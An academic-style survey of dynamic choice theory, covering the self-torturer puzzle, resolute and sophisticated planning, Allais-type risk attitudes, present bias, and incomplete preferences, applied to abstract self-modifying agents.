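In another puzzle, by the philosopher Warren Quinn, the agent's values don't change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, but the high ones are excruciating. Once a week he can try all the settings and then decide whether to move up one from where he was. He gets \$10,000 each time he moves up, but can never permanently go back down.

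The man always prefers the next setting to his present one, because he gains \$10,000 and can't feel the difference. But he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle. If he follows them each week, he ends up with \$10 million and in unbearable pain.

Quinn's solution is to plan at the start where to stop, and stick to the plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that a planner should avoid changing a plan in ways he will later regret. The self-torturer would regret changing his plan every week, so he has a reason to keep to it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference* describes Finkelstein's stronger claim that, even without a plan, it may be rational to resist a temptation simply because one will regret giving in.

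Regret can't protect Gandhi in this way. The original Gandhi would be horrified by the killer he might become, but the killer wouldn't regret the change. An appeal to regret works best when the agent still has its original values at the end.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou offers a solution that doesn't depend on a plan. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, explains that she considers the man's cyclic preferences rational. Wherever he stops, he would have preferred the next setting. He can also sort the settings into categories, such as terrible and fantastic, and his ranking of these has no cycle. Andreou's rule is that he mustn't choose from a lower category when a higher one is available. He may stop anywhere in the best category, even though he would prefer the next setting.

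On this view, a self-modifying agent would only need its successor to sort outcomes the same way, not to respect an old plan. The pills could undermine this too, because a Gandhi who minded killing less might put more outcomes in the best category.

Budolfson suggests that the man's preferences aren't rational. He points out that additional money usually matters less the more one has, so at some setting another \$10,000 stops being worth the extra pain. Suppose that each step adds pain worth −6, and that the $n$th payment is worth $10 - n/100$. The first 399 steps make the man better off, the 400th makes no difference, and every later step makes him worse off. At setting 1,000 he is worse off than at 0, as in Quinn's story. On this account, the man should stop preferring the next setting once he reaches the best one. Economists reason the same way about the best level of pollution, even though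 each small increase does little harm.

### Why this stopping point and not the next?

Even if there is a best setting, it may be hard to say why the man should stop there. Budolfson imagines someone who starts at the best setting, knows it, and has a single chance to go up one setting for \$10,000. Accepting might seem rational, since it brings a significant sum for seemingly insignificant extra pain. Budolfson notes that this challenge applies to any supposedly unique stopping point, including one the agent chose in a plan.

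He asks whether Andreou would defend the man's preferences by the general principle that someone may prefer an option if it is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. Many philosophers would reject this principle because it permits a series of choices whose insignificant drawbacks add up to something terrible. Andreou could accept it, since her categories are supposed to stop the man before that happens.

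A Schelling fence, such as a midnight bedtime, gives a different kind of reason for stopping. Someone who plays past the most obvious stopping point has little reason to expect that he will stop at a less obvious one, such as 12:10, even though midnight isn't a better bedtime. He should therefore treat playing past midnight as a step towards playing all night. The agent in the graded example has no such reason to stop after one step, because it prefers the end of the series to stopping.

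The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think the exact stopping point needn't matter. In their example, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second will never prevent him from finishing the memo, but a long enough break will. Rationality requires him to stop in time, but not at a moment he fixed in advance. This explains how he can stop without a plan, provided he still wants to finish the memo.

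Budolfson also doubts that the self-torturer could make a sensible plan at the start, because trying a setting for a moment wouldn't tell him what it is like to live with the pain or with so much money. Budolfson recommends that the self-torturer continue until he can tell that he has passed the best setting, and then stop. Budolfson counts this against Andreou's view, which would let the self-torturer stop at the low end of the best category before he could know that he had reached it.

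This advice assumes that the man remains a good judge of his own situation, which may not be true of a self-modifying agent. In the graded example, an agent that has taken two steps does better by its own standards to continue, even though it has already gone too far by the starting agent's. An agent whose values stay the same can learn more before deciding where to stop, but one whose values change with each step may have to decide while it knows very little about the later steps.

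### Updateless agents

Some decision theorists want an agent to keep to good plans without special resolve. In updateless decision theory, the agent works out which policy would have been best from its original standpoint and follows it, even when another choice looks better given what it has since learned.

Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Once the agent sees tails, it can only lose by paying. An updateless agent pays anyway, because the policy of paying was worth \$45 on average before the toss. A resolute agent that had adopted this policy in advance would also pay.

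One proposal in the debate about updatelessness is to call a decision theory "dynamically stable" if it and its resolute version always act alike. An agent that follows such a theory never needs commitments. Sophisticated choice isn't dynamically stable, because in Tree 2 it leads the agent to buy the seal, whereas a resolute agent can keep A for free. Dynamic stability doesn't imply that an agent keeps its preferences, since even a resolute starting agent chooses to change its values by one step in the graded example.

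Sylvester Kollin objected that this definition sounds question-begging, and asked whether dynamic instability is a problem. Measuring a theory by its resolute version already takes resolute choice as the standard. Someone who accepts separability would expect a rational agent to differ sometimes from its resolute version, and wouldn't see this as a fault.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* makes a similar complaint from the other side, that Gustafsson's case against resolute choice relies on separability, which defenders of updatelessness reject. So neither argument is likely to persuade someone who doesn't already accept its premises.

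Kollin also noted that "resolute" sometimes refers to an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes to a way of taking the earlier parts of a decision tree into account. A successor could delete the ability to make commitments. An updateless agent has no separate commitment to delete, because it decides by following the original policy.

However, this protects the starting agent's plan only if its successors also judge policies by the starting agent's values. Suppose each agent in the graded example is updateless about information but judges policies by its own values. Each then follows the policy that is best for the whole series by those values, so together they take all three steps, as naive agents would.

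## Risk attitudes and present bias: agents that depart from plans they ranked best

An agent with an unusual attitude to risk, or with present bias, can rank all its plans at the start and pick out the one it likes best, but later it would rather do something else. If it is resolute, it carries out the original plan anyway, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences may have no best plan to carry out.

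### Allais' lottery in two stages

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Allais' puzzle, many people prefer a 100-ticket lottery that pays \$2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 to one that pays \$2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. They prefer it because they will probably win nothing in either lottery, so one more losing ticket hardly matters.

Now suppose that the draw has two stages. The agent first learns whether its ticket is among the first 34. If it isn't, the agent gets nothing. If it is, the agent chooses between \$2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of \$2,500. Before the draw, a plan to gamble gives a 33% chance of \$2,500, since

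$$\frac{34}{100}\times\frac{33}{34}=\frac{33}{100},$$

and a plan to take the certain sum gives a 34% chance of \$2,400. The agent prefers the plan to gamble. But assume that once it knows its ticket is among the first 34, it prefers the certain \$2,400. The original puzzle doesn't include this choice, so this is an extra assumption. It is a natural one, because the agent would now be risking money that it could have for sure.

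| Agent | What it does | What it faces before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to gamble, then takes the certain sum | 34% chance of \$2,400 |
| Sophisticated, unable to bind itself | Expects to take the certain sum, and does | 34% chance of \$2,400 |
| Sophisticated, able to rewrite its later self for \$1 | Pays, then gambles | 33% chance of \$2,500, less \$1 in every case |
| Resolute | Gambles as planned | 33% chance of \$2,500 |

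Foresight alone doesn't help here, because the agent has no earlier choice in which to use it. If the agent can rewrite its later self before the draw, it has a reason to pay \$1 to do so, as long as that is too little to reverse its preference between the two plans. The resolute agent gambles on the same tickets for free, so it ends up \$1 richer than the agent that pays, whichever ticket comes up.

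### What the rewrite has to change

The obvious rewrite makes the later self prefer the gamble. This works for the lottery above but fails in the other half of Allais' puzzle, where tickets 35 to 100 pay \$2,400 whatever the agent chooses. If the agent learns that its ticket is among the first 34, it faces the same choice as before. But in this lottery, the plan to take the certain sum guarantees the agent \$2,400 whichever ticket it holds, and many of the people who preferred the gamble in the first lottery rank this plan above gambling. If the agent shares that ranking, the rewrite would make it gamble and so depart from its best plan.

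An agent that prefers the same option after the news in both lotteries will depart from its plan in one of them. If it always takes the certain sum at the second stage, it departs from its plan in the first lottery, and if it always gambles, it departs from its plan in the second.

To carry out its favourite plan in both lotteries, the later self has to consider what the other 66 tickets would have paid, although it knows it doesn't hold one of them. Machina and McClennen both allow this when they reject separability. A starting agent that expects both lotteries would want this more complicated rewrite, because it judges the result by its own ranking of whole plans.

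The rewritten agent still violates Independence. It gambles if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing and takes the certain sum if they pay \$2,400, although in each case those tickets pay the same whichever option it chooses. The agent is therefore under pressure to become one that carries out its plans, but not necessarily one that maximises expected utility. It could also stop departing from its plans by changing its ranking of them to fit expected utility theory, but in one of the lotteries it would then choose the plan it now ranks lower.

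In *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, Etchart-Vincent (2002) reaches a similar conclusion in general terms, explaining that when an agent has complete, transitive and continuous preferences, keeping its plans requires it to satisfy Independence only if it also accepts separability and the reduction of compound lotteries. Reduction requires the agent to treat a lottery in stages like a single lottery with the same overall probabilities.

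An agent could give up reduction instead of separability, so that it would not have to treat a 34% chance of a 33/34 chance as a 33% chance. It could then prefer the 33% chance of \$2,500 in a single draw but plan from the start to take the certain \$2,400 when the draw has two stages. It would keep this plan without needing resolve or having to rewrite itself. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate reduction, but that probabilities in a decision tree are hard to calculate without it. The agent would also have to care about how many stages a draw has, even when it makes no choices between them.

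### Buchak's risk-weighted agent

The philosopher Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends agents with preferences like these. In her theory, an agent has utilities, probabilities and a function $r$ that expresses its attitude to risk. Suppose that an option's possible outcomes, from worst to best, are $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and let $P_j$ be the probability of getting $x_j$ or something higher on the list. The option's risk-weighted expected utility is then

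$$u(x_1)+\sum_{j=2}^{n} r(P_j)\,\bigl[u(x_j)-u(x_{j-1})\bigr].$$

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of getting at least that much. If $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. In Buchak's example, an agent called Rhoda has $r(p)=p^2$. She values a coin toss that gives her 100 units of utility or nothing at only 25, because $r(\tfrac12)=\tfrac14$.

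Suppose Rhoda gives a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 10 to \$2,400 and 11 to \$2,500. Her values for the options in Allais' puzzle are then:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of \$2,500 | 0.33² × 11 | 1.198 |
| 34% chance of \$2,400 | 0.34² × 10 | 1.156 |
| \$2,400 for certain | 10 | 10 |
| \$2,500 on 33 tickets, \$2,400 on 66, nothing on one | 0.99² × 10 + 0.33² × 1 | 9.910 |
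| 33/34 chance of \$2,500 | (33/34)² × 11 | 10.362 |

Rhoda has the preferences that Allais described, but unlike the agent in the first example, she still wants to gamble after learning that her ticket is among the first 34. So she keeps her plan in the first lottery and departs from it in the second.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs bases a criticism on a case of this kind. Suppose, with the numbers above, that Rhoda faces the second lottery and can choose between the options either without any news or after learning whether her ticket is among the first 34. The news comes with a bonus that adds 0.05 to her utility whatever happens. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will gamble after good news. Accepting the news is then worth 9.910 + 0.05 = 9.960 to her, while refusing it and taking \$2,400 is worth 10, so she refuses both the news and the bonus. If she had accepted them and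 then taken the \$2,400, she would have had 10.05 for certain.

This would never happen to an agent that maximised expected utility and revised its probabilities in the standard way. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent always wants free evidence that might bear on its decision.

Briggs concludes that Rhoda chooses a strategy that is certain to turn out worse than another available to her. Buchak agrees that this would be irrational, but denies that the better strategy is available to a sophisticated chooser. Sophisticated choice makes most sense if an agent is a series of stages that each decide by their own preferences. A stage can influence later ones only in the ways it could influence other people, such as by offering them rewards or removing some of their options. None of Rhoda's stages can choose both to accept the news and to take the \$2,400 afterwards.

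If instead an agent is a single chooser that lasts through time, Rhoda can choose that strategy, but then she should be resolute and carry it out. Buchak doesn't decide between these two pictures of an agent, but she argues that a critic can't combine sophisticated choice from the first picture with the second picture's claim that the better strategy is available.

She also compares Rhoda's stages to two players in a game. Both would be better off if they accepted the bonus and took the \$2,400, but on the usual view neither is irrational, because each does as well as it can given what the other will do.

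Gustafsson answers a similar defence of cyclic preferences by pointing out that the cycle itself keeps the agent from securing the better sequence of choices. A critic could likewise blame Rhoda's attitude to risk, which makes her want her later self to take the \$2,400 but then makes her want to gamble once she hears the good news. Buchak thinks such preferences can still be rational, even though an agent needs foresight or resolve to act well on them.

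The dispute over what is available changes if Rhoda can rewrite herself. Suppose she can make her later self take the \$2,400 at a loss of $k$ in utility. Even if she is only a series of stages, her first stage can now secure the better strategy. She accepts the news and rewrites herself if 10.05 − $k$ is more than 10, that is, if $k$ is less than 0.05. If $k$ is larger, she refuses the news as before. Briggs's criticism is therefore strongest when Rhoda can't change her later self at a loss below 0.05.

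### Parts without a fixed value

Briggs also objects that part of a plan has no stable value for an agent like Rhoda, which deprives her of a useful way to simplify decisions. An agent that maximises expected utility can replace a later choice with a single number when it works backwards. In the second lottery, Rhoda values the 33/34 chance of \$2,500 at 10.362. If she put that number in place of the gamble, she would value the plan at

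$$10+0.34^2\times 0.362\approx 10.04,$$

and would prefer it to a certain \$2,400. But when she counts every outcome separately, the plan is worth only 9.910, so the shortcut gives her the wrong answer.

So when Rhoda uses backward induction, she has to pass back the whole prospect that a later choice leads to, rather than a single value. This could be a serious burden for an agent planning a long series of rewrites, since the number of possible outcomes may grow at every step. Buchak maintains that Rhoda can still simplify her decisions in natural ways, but accepts that Briggs has found a practical drawback of the theory.

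Other critics argue against Buchak's theory on the grounds that an agent should judge whole courses of action. If Rhoda judges one coin toss for 100 or nothing, she values it at 25. If she judges 100 independent tosses as a single plan and the payoffs add up, she values the plan at about 4,720, or 47 per toss. An agent that maximised expected utility would value each toss at 50. Over many tosses, the good and bad results mostly cancel out, so Rhoda faces less risk per toss.

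A resolute Rhoda who made one plan for all her choices might therefore behave almost like an expected utility maximiser, even though nobody had rewritten her preferences. This works only if she faces many independent risks of roughly similar size. A single rewrite that could ruin her would still be a large risk in any plan.

### Putting off a repair

An agent with present bias gives full weight to what happens today and a lower weight, $\beta$, to everything afterwards. If $u_t$ is what it gains or loses on day $t$, it values a plan on that day at

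$$u_t+\beta\sum_{s>t}u_s,\qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

The formula has no other discounting, so the agent gives tomorrow and a day next month the same weight, $\beta$. When tomorrow comes, the agent gives it full weight but still gives every later day only $\beta$.

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5 and that the agent can repair a fault in itself. The repair costs 4.2 on the day the agent does it and brings a later benefit of 10, minus 1 for every day it has waited. On the first day, repairing at once is worth

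$$-4.2+0.5\times 10=0.8.$$

Repairing tomorrow puts the cost in the future too, so the agent now values it at

$$0.5\times(9-4.2)=2.4.$$

The same calculation for later days gives the following values. Never doing the repair is worth 0.

| Days already waited | Repair today | Repair tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
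| 5 | −1.7 | −0.1 |

The naive agent compares the two columns and always finds that doing the repair tomorrow is better by 1.6, so each day it plans to do the repair the next day. After five days even that plan is worth less than doing nothing, so the agent gives up and leaves the fault in place. It never decided against the repair while the repair was still worth planning.

The sophisticated agent works backwards. The benefit disappears after ten days, so we can treat that day as the last chance to repair. The agent wouldn't repair then, because it would bear a cost of 4.2 for no benefit. It wouldn't repair the day before either, because the immediate cost outweighs half the benefit. The same is true of every earlier day back to the one after two days' waiting, when repairing is worth −0.2. After one day's waiting, the agent therefore has to choose between repairing at once, worth 0.3, and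 never repairing, worth 0, so it repairs. Knowing this, on the first day it compares 0.8 for repairing at once with 2.4 for repairing tomorrow, and waits one day.

The resolute agent also waits one day, since that was the best plan at the start. The two agents have different reasons on the second day. The sophisticated agent repairs because it knows that it would otherwise never do so, and the resolute agent repairs because it planned to. If the repair costs a little more, they act differently:

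| Cost of the repair | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Never | Tomorrow | Tomorrow |
| 4.7 | Never | Today | Tomorrow |
| 5.2 | Never | Never | Tomorrow |

At a cost of 4.7, the sophisticated agent does the repair today because it can't trust itself to do it tomorrow. At a cost of 5.2, it isn't willing to do the repair on any day, although it would like its later self to do it. It can then get the repair done only through resolve or by binding its later self.

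A resolute agent's plan still reflects the present bias it had on the day it made the plan. An agent that gave every day equal weight would do the repair at once in all three cases, because waiting costs 1 and gains nothing. When the repair cost is 4.7, the sophisticated agent also does the repair at once, but the resolute agent keeps to a plan that puts it off. If the resolute agent had made its plan a day earlier, it would have planned to do the repair today.

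A self-modifying agent might instead remove the bias from its successor. If the repair costs 5.2, an unbiased successor would gain 9 − 5.2 = 3.8 by doing it tomorrow and would have no reason to wait longer. The present agent values that gain at 1.9, so it would give up anything less than 1.9 today to make the change. It already gives equal weight to all the days after today, and it wants a successor that does the same. In this case, the pressure to keep plans therefore leads to coherent preferences, but only from tomorrow. A naive agent wouldn't make the change, because it already expects its later selves to follow its plan.

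### How bad can the delay be?

Foresight might do worse in problems other than the repair. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, study this question for any task that a graph without loops can represent. The points of the graph are situations, the arrows are steps with fixed costs, and the agent has to get from a starting point to a goal. At each point, the agent multiplies the cost of its next step by $b$, which is greater than 1, and counts all later steps at their true cost. This is the same bias as before, with $b=1/\beta$.

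They prove that a sophisticated agent never pays more than $b$ times the lowest possible cost. Let $C_s(x)$ be what it pays in total from point $x$, and $C_o(x)$ the lowest possible cost from there. Suppose that the cheapest route from $x$ goes next to $y$, by a step that costs $c$. The agent could have gone to $y$, so whatever it chose instead seemed no more expensive. The true cost of its choice can't exceed the cost as it seemed, because the bias only makes the next step look worse. Therefore

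$$C_s(x)\;\le\; b\,c+C_s(y)\;\le\; b\,c+b\,C_o(y)\;=\;b\,C_o(x).$$

The middle step assumes that the result already holds at $y$, which is closer to the goal, so one can prove the result first for points next to the goal and then work backwards.

A naive agent has no such protection. Suppose that $b$ is 2 and a task has to be finished within ten days, at a cost that is 1 today and rises by 50% each day. Before the last day, doing the task now feels like twice its current cost, while doing it tomorrow feels like 1.5 times its current cost. The naive agent therefore waits until the last day, when the task costs about 57.7. This final cost grows exponentially with the length of the deadline. The sophisticated agent does the task on the first day at a cost of 1, because it predicts that if it waited, it would wait two days and the cost would be 2.25.

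An agent may also know that it has a bias but misjudge how strong it is. If it underestimates its bias, its costs can still grow exponentially, as a naive agent's can. If it overestimates its bias as $b'$, its cost is never more than $b'$ times the lowest cost. An agent that is unsure how biased its successors will be therefore has some reason to assume too much bias rather than too little.

These results concern the worst case, and a naive agent sometimes does better than a sophisticated one. Let $b$ be 2 again. The first route costs 10 now, followed by a choice between paying 1 immediately or 1.9 after another delay. The second costs nothing now and 21.8 later. The naive agent expects to pay the 1, so it values the cost of the first route at 20 + 1 = 21 and chooses that route. It then delays the payment and pays 11.9 in total. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, so it values the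 cost of the first route at 20 + 1.9 = 21.9 and chooses the second, paying 21.8. It predicted its behavior correctly, but its bias made the cheaper route seem 0.1 more expensive.

### Collecting benefits instead of paying costs

The ranking of the two agents reverses when they collect benefits instead of incurring costs. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always gets at least $1/b$ of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share of it.

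Suppose that an agent can install one upgrade, which is worth 1 today and grows in value by 50% each day for ten days. The whole benefit comes on the day of installation, and $b$ is 2. The naive agent plans to wait until the last day, when the upgrade will be worth 57.7. On the day before, it gives in and takes 38.4, which feels like 76.9. The sophisticated agent foresees this. Two days before the end, it would be choosing between an immediate upgrade that feels like 51.3 and one worth 38.4 the next day, so it would install the upgrade immediately. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the agent installs the upgrade on the first day, when it is worth 1.

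Locking a single option may be enough to help the agent. If it couldn't install the upgrade on the day before the last, it would be willing to wait on every earlier day and would get the full 57.7. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in any such graph, removing a small share of the steps can greatly reduce the worst possible loss.

They also show that a larger reward can make a sophisticated agent give up a task. In their example, $b$ is 2 and the first stage has a cost of 3. The agent can then finish at a cost of 3, or incur no cost for now and a cost of 5 later.

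- If the reward is 9, the agent knows that it would never pay the 5, which would feel like 10 when the time came. It would therefore pay the 3. At the start the whole task feels like 6 + 3 = 9, so it begins.
- If the reward is 10, it would be willing to pay the 5 later, so it would put the payment off. At the start the task now feels like 6 + 5 = 11, and it doesn't begin.
- If the reward is 11, it begins and puts off the payment.

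Making a self-repair more valuable might stop an agent from starting it, because its successor would have enough reason to finish the repair late.

### What the graphs leave out

The graphs can represent some features of self-modification. A point can stand for a design as well as a situation, so a rewrite can open some later steps and close others. Removing arrows represents a lock, though Kleinberg and colleagues remove them before the agent starts and don't ask whether the biased agent would choose to do so. An agent can return to an earlier design even in a graph without loops if the graph has a separate point for that design on each day.

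In their model, every stage of the agent has the same bias, so no rewrite can strengthen or remove it. The proof for sophisticated agents doesn't need this assumption, though. If $b$ varies from one point to another and the agent predicts each value correctly, the same steps show that its cost is at most the largest $b$ times the lowest possible cost. The result therefore also covers an agent that correctly predicts how its rewrites will strengthen or remove its bias.

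The fixed costs are a more serious restriction. All the stages assign the same true cost to each step and differ only in how much weight they give the present. In the graded example, the starting agent values the end of the series at −10 and its successor values it at 6, so no single set of costs can represent both. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how much an agent can lose, by its own standards, when its successor wants something else.

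## Incomplete preferences: keeping to a plan without choosing against oneself

An agent with gaps in its preferences can lose something it values without ever preferring the choice that loses it. Suppose an agent prefers design A plus to design A, but has no preference between design B and either of them. It starts with A plus and can change to B, and then from B to A. Its preferences stay the same throughout and rule out neither change, so it may make both. It then has A, when it could have kept A plus by doing nothing.

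An agent indifferent between A and B would be safe, because it would prefer A plus to B and so refuse the first change.

A myopic agent may make both changes. A naive agent may too, because it can set out to become B, but once only B and A are left, its preferences permit either. A sophisticated agent can't predict its second choice from its preferences, because they leave that choice open. A resolute agent can plan to end with A plus or with B, but not with A, since it prefers A plus to A. If it planned to become B, it refuses the second change.

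This refusal is easier to defend than the one in Tree 2, where a resolute agent has to turn down C even though it prefers C to A. Here the agent turns down A without preferring it to B, so the plan only settles a choice that the agent's preferences leave open. Gustafsson calls this limited kind of resolve the Conservative Approach.

### Two rules for avoiding the loss

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests a policy of never settling for an option after turning down one that you prefer to it. An agent that gave up A plus for B would then refuse A. But the policy does not help an agent that starts with A and can change first to B and then to A plus. If it refuses the first change, it has turned down only B, so the policy lets it keep A.

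Thornley's later "Caprice Rule" compares whole sequences of trades. It represents an agent with gaps by several utility functions, which may disagree. The rule has two parts:

- Don't make a sequence of trades that leads to X if another available sequence leads to some Y that none of the functions ranks below X and at least one ranks above it.
- Choose arbitrarily or at random among the remaining sequences.

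One function might assign 2 to A plus, 1 to A and 3 to B, while another assigns them 2, 1 and 0. Both rank A plus above A, but the first ranks B highest and the second ranks it lowest. The rule therefore excludes A in both examples and allows either A plus or B.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a similar rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rational preferences need not be complete and so need not be transitive either. Bradley requires only "Suzumura consistency", which means that if an agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, and the chain returns to its starting point, then none of these preferences may be strict.

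Bradley's agent first eliminates every option that it ranks strictly below another. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until there are no more options to eliminate. The remaining options are "strongly maximal".

Under Petersen's rule, an agent may follow a plan from a given choice point if the plan meets two conditions:

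- (a) It is strongly maximal among the plans the agent can still follow.
- (b) At no earlier point did the agent strictly prefer another plan that was then available.

Condition (b) only breaks ties between plans that pass (a), so the rule never requires a choice against a strict preference. In the first example, B and A both pass (a) at the second choice, but A fails (b) because the agent could have kept A plus.

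### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls a money pump "forcing" if an agent's preferences compel it to accept a sure loss, and "non-forcing" if they only permit a sure loss or a missed gain. An agent is unexploitable if it is immune to forcing pumps, and opportunistic if it is immune to non-forcing ones. It is invulnerable if it is both, though opportunism already implies unexploitability. Trading A plus for B and then B for A is a non-forcing pump.

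His main results assume Suzumura consistency, which excludes cyclic preferences:

| Way of choosing | Result | Chance events allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, using strong maximality | Unexploitable | None |
| Naive, using Petersen's rule | Opportunistic | Those whose probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated, using strong maximality | Not always opportunistic | |
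| Sophisticated, using Petersen's rule | Opportunistic | Any, including those whose probability depends on the agent's later plans |

The sophisticated agents use a procedure from Rabinowicz to deal with ties. When an agent has no preference between two branches, it solves the whole problem once for each branch, then compares the solutions. The last row also covers cases in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of what the agent will do. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents because, by definition, they never carry out a plan that was inferior from an earlier standpoint.

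His "naive" agent isn't naive in Gustafsson's sense, because it also considers what it passed up earlier, and to that extent it gives up separability. It may still switch from one acceptable plan to another, so it doesn't have to be fully resolute. But it needs to remember its earlier options, and a careless self-modification could erase that memory.

### Why keep to a plan one doesn't prefer?

Gustafsson objects that nothing makes it irrational to depart from such a plan. Once the agent has become B, it can't return to A plus, and it has no preference between staying B and becoming A. If separability holds, having given up A plus gives it no reason to turn down A. A rational agent may therefore take A, so conservative resolve doesn't explain why ending up with A instead of A plus would be a mistake.

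This objection rests on the premise that an agent's preference between two options shouldn't depend on the past. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) doesn't try to refute this premise, but replies that it hardly matters whether an artificial agent is irrational in this sense. An agent can clearly make a plan and keep to it, and if developers can train it to do so, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences.

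This reply doesn't answer Gustafsson's claim about rationality, but it is a good answer to a prediction about what agents will do. In Tree 2, the agent wants C at the last offer, so it has a reason to delete its resolve. An agent that has become B has no such reason, because it doesn't prefer A to B. But it also has no strong reason to protect its resolve, so it might lose that resolve in a rewrite made for some other purpose.

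### Would the agent fill its own gaps?

Some writers expect an agent to foresee the danger and complete its preferences in advance. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, describe a system that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of those. They call such preferences "strongly incomplete".

They think of the system as a group of subagents that makes a trade only if it is an improvement for the group. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the system starts with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, or starts with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The system has four plans:

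| Plan | Result | Complete ranking it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | ½ mushroom, ½ anchovy | None |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Accept only pepperoni | ½ mushroom, ½ pepperoni | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Accept both swaps | ½ anchovy, ½ pepperoni | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |

By default, the system refuses both swaps. But accepting both gives it the same chance of anchovy and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so the subagents have a reason to agree beforehand to accept both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system that makes undominated choices must, with probability 1, end up with preferences that are no longer strongly incomplete, but they don't establish which preferences those will be.

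Petersen replies that this assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent using his rule would exclude the first plan and could follow any of the other three. It would thus avoid the inferior result without changing its preferences.

One can also dispute whether refusing both swaps is inferior. Depending on how the coin lands, accepting replaces mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni, and in neither case does the system prefer the new topping to the old one. A principle called Statewise Maximality therefore permits it not to prefer accepting both swaps to refusing both. Stochastic Dominance, which compares only the chances of each result, requires it to prefer accepting both.

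In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance in such cases. If they are right, the system has a reason to abandon its default, though this doesn't settle whether it must also change its preferences.

### A choice between staying incomplete and becoming complete

One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post put a similar argument in the form of a decision tree. The agent starts with A and can change to B and then to A plus. Before making either choice, it can also choose whether to fill the gap between A and B. If it leaves the gap, it changes to B with probability $q$, and then goes on to A plus with probability $p$. If it fills the gap, it always changes to B. The commenter proposed two versions of this:

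| | A | A plus | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay incomplete | $1-q$ | $qp$ | $q(1-p)$ |
| Become complete, first version | 0 | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| Become complete, revised version | 0 | $1-q(1-p)$ | $q(1-p)$ |

At first the commenter claimed that completing the agent's preferences dominated leaving them incomplete, so the agent would pay to complete them. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both ½. Leaving them incomplete gives a 50% chance of A and a 25% chance each of A plus and B. The first version of completing them gives a 50% chance each of A plus and B, so it turns some of the chance of A into a chance of B, which the agent doesn't prefer to A.

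An agent might care about memory and speed as separate goods. If A has more memory and B is faster, getting B instead of A gives the agent more speed but less memory. Thornley counts a strategy as dominated only if the alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none, so completing the agent's preferences doesn't dominate here.

He distinguishes two ways of comparing lotteries state by state, where a state settles every chance event. One lottery "statewise dominates" another if the agent likes its outcome at least as much in every state and more in at least one. It merely "pseudodominates" the other if, in some of the remaining states, the agent has a gap between the two outcomes. Thornley thinks a capable agent will plausibly prefer lotteries that dominate, but not ones that only pseudodominate, because pseudodominance can go round in a circle. For example, take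 three equally likely states:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A plus | B | A |
| Y | A | A plus | B |
| Z | B | A | A plus |

X pseudodominates Y because X does better in state 1 and there is a gap between their outcomes in each of the other two states. Likewise, Y pseudodominates Z because of state 2, and Z pseudodominates X because of state 3. An agent that preferred whichever lottery pseudodominated would have cyclic preferences, even though all three lotteries give the same chance of each design.

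The revised version of completing avoids this problem by leaving the chance of B unchanged. With the same numbers, it gives a 75% chance of A plus and a 25% chance of B, so its only effect is to replace A with A plus. An agent that accepts Stochastic Dominance would prefer this and might give something up to get it.

But the argument works only if the agent would otherwise sometimes keep A. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule never keeps A in this tree, because it could have A plus instead, so $q$ is 1 and all three rows of the table are the same. The commenter withdrew the argument for this reason and concluded that the rule makes self-modification pointless.

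The argument regains some force if the second change is uncertain. Suppose that after giving up A for B, the agent has only a 50% chance of being able to change to A plus. It can keep A, give up A and take A plus if possible, or give up A and stay at B regardless. Thornley points out that if the agent has no preference between any two of these plans, none of them is dominated.

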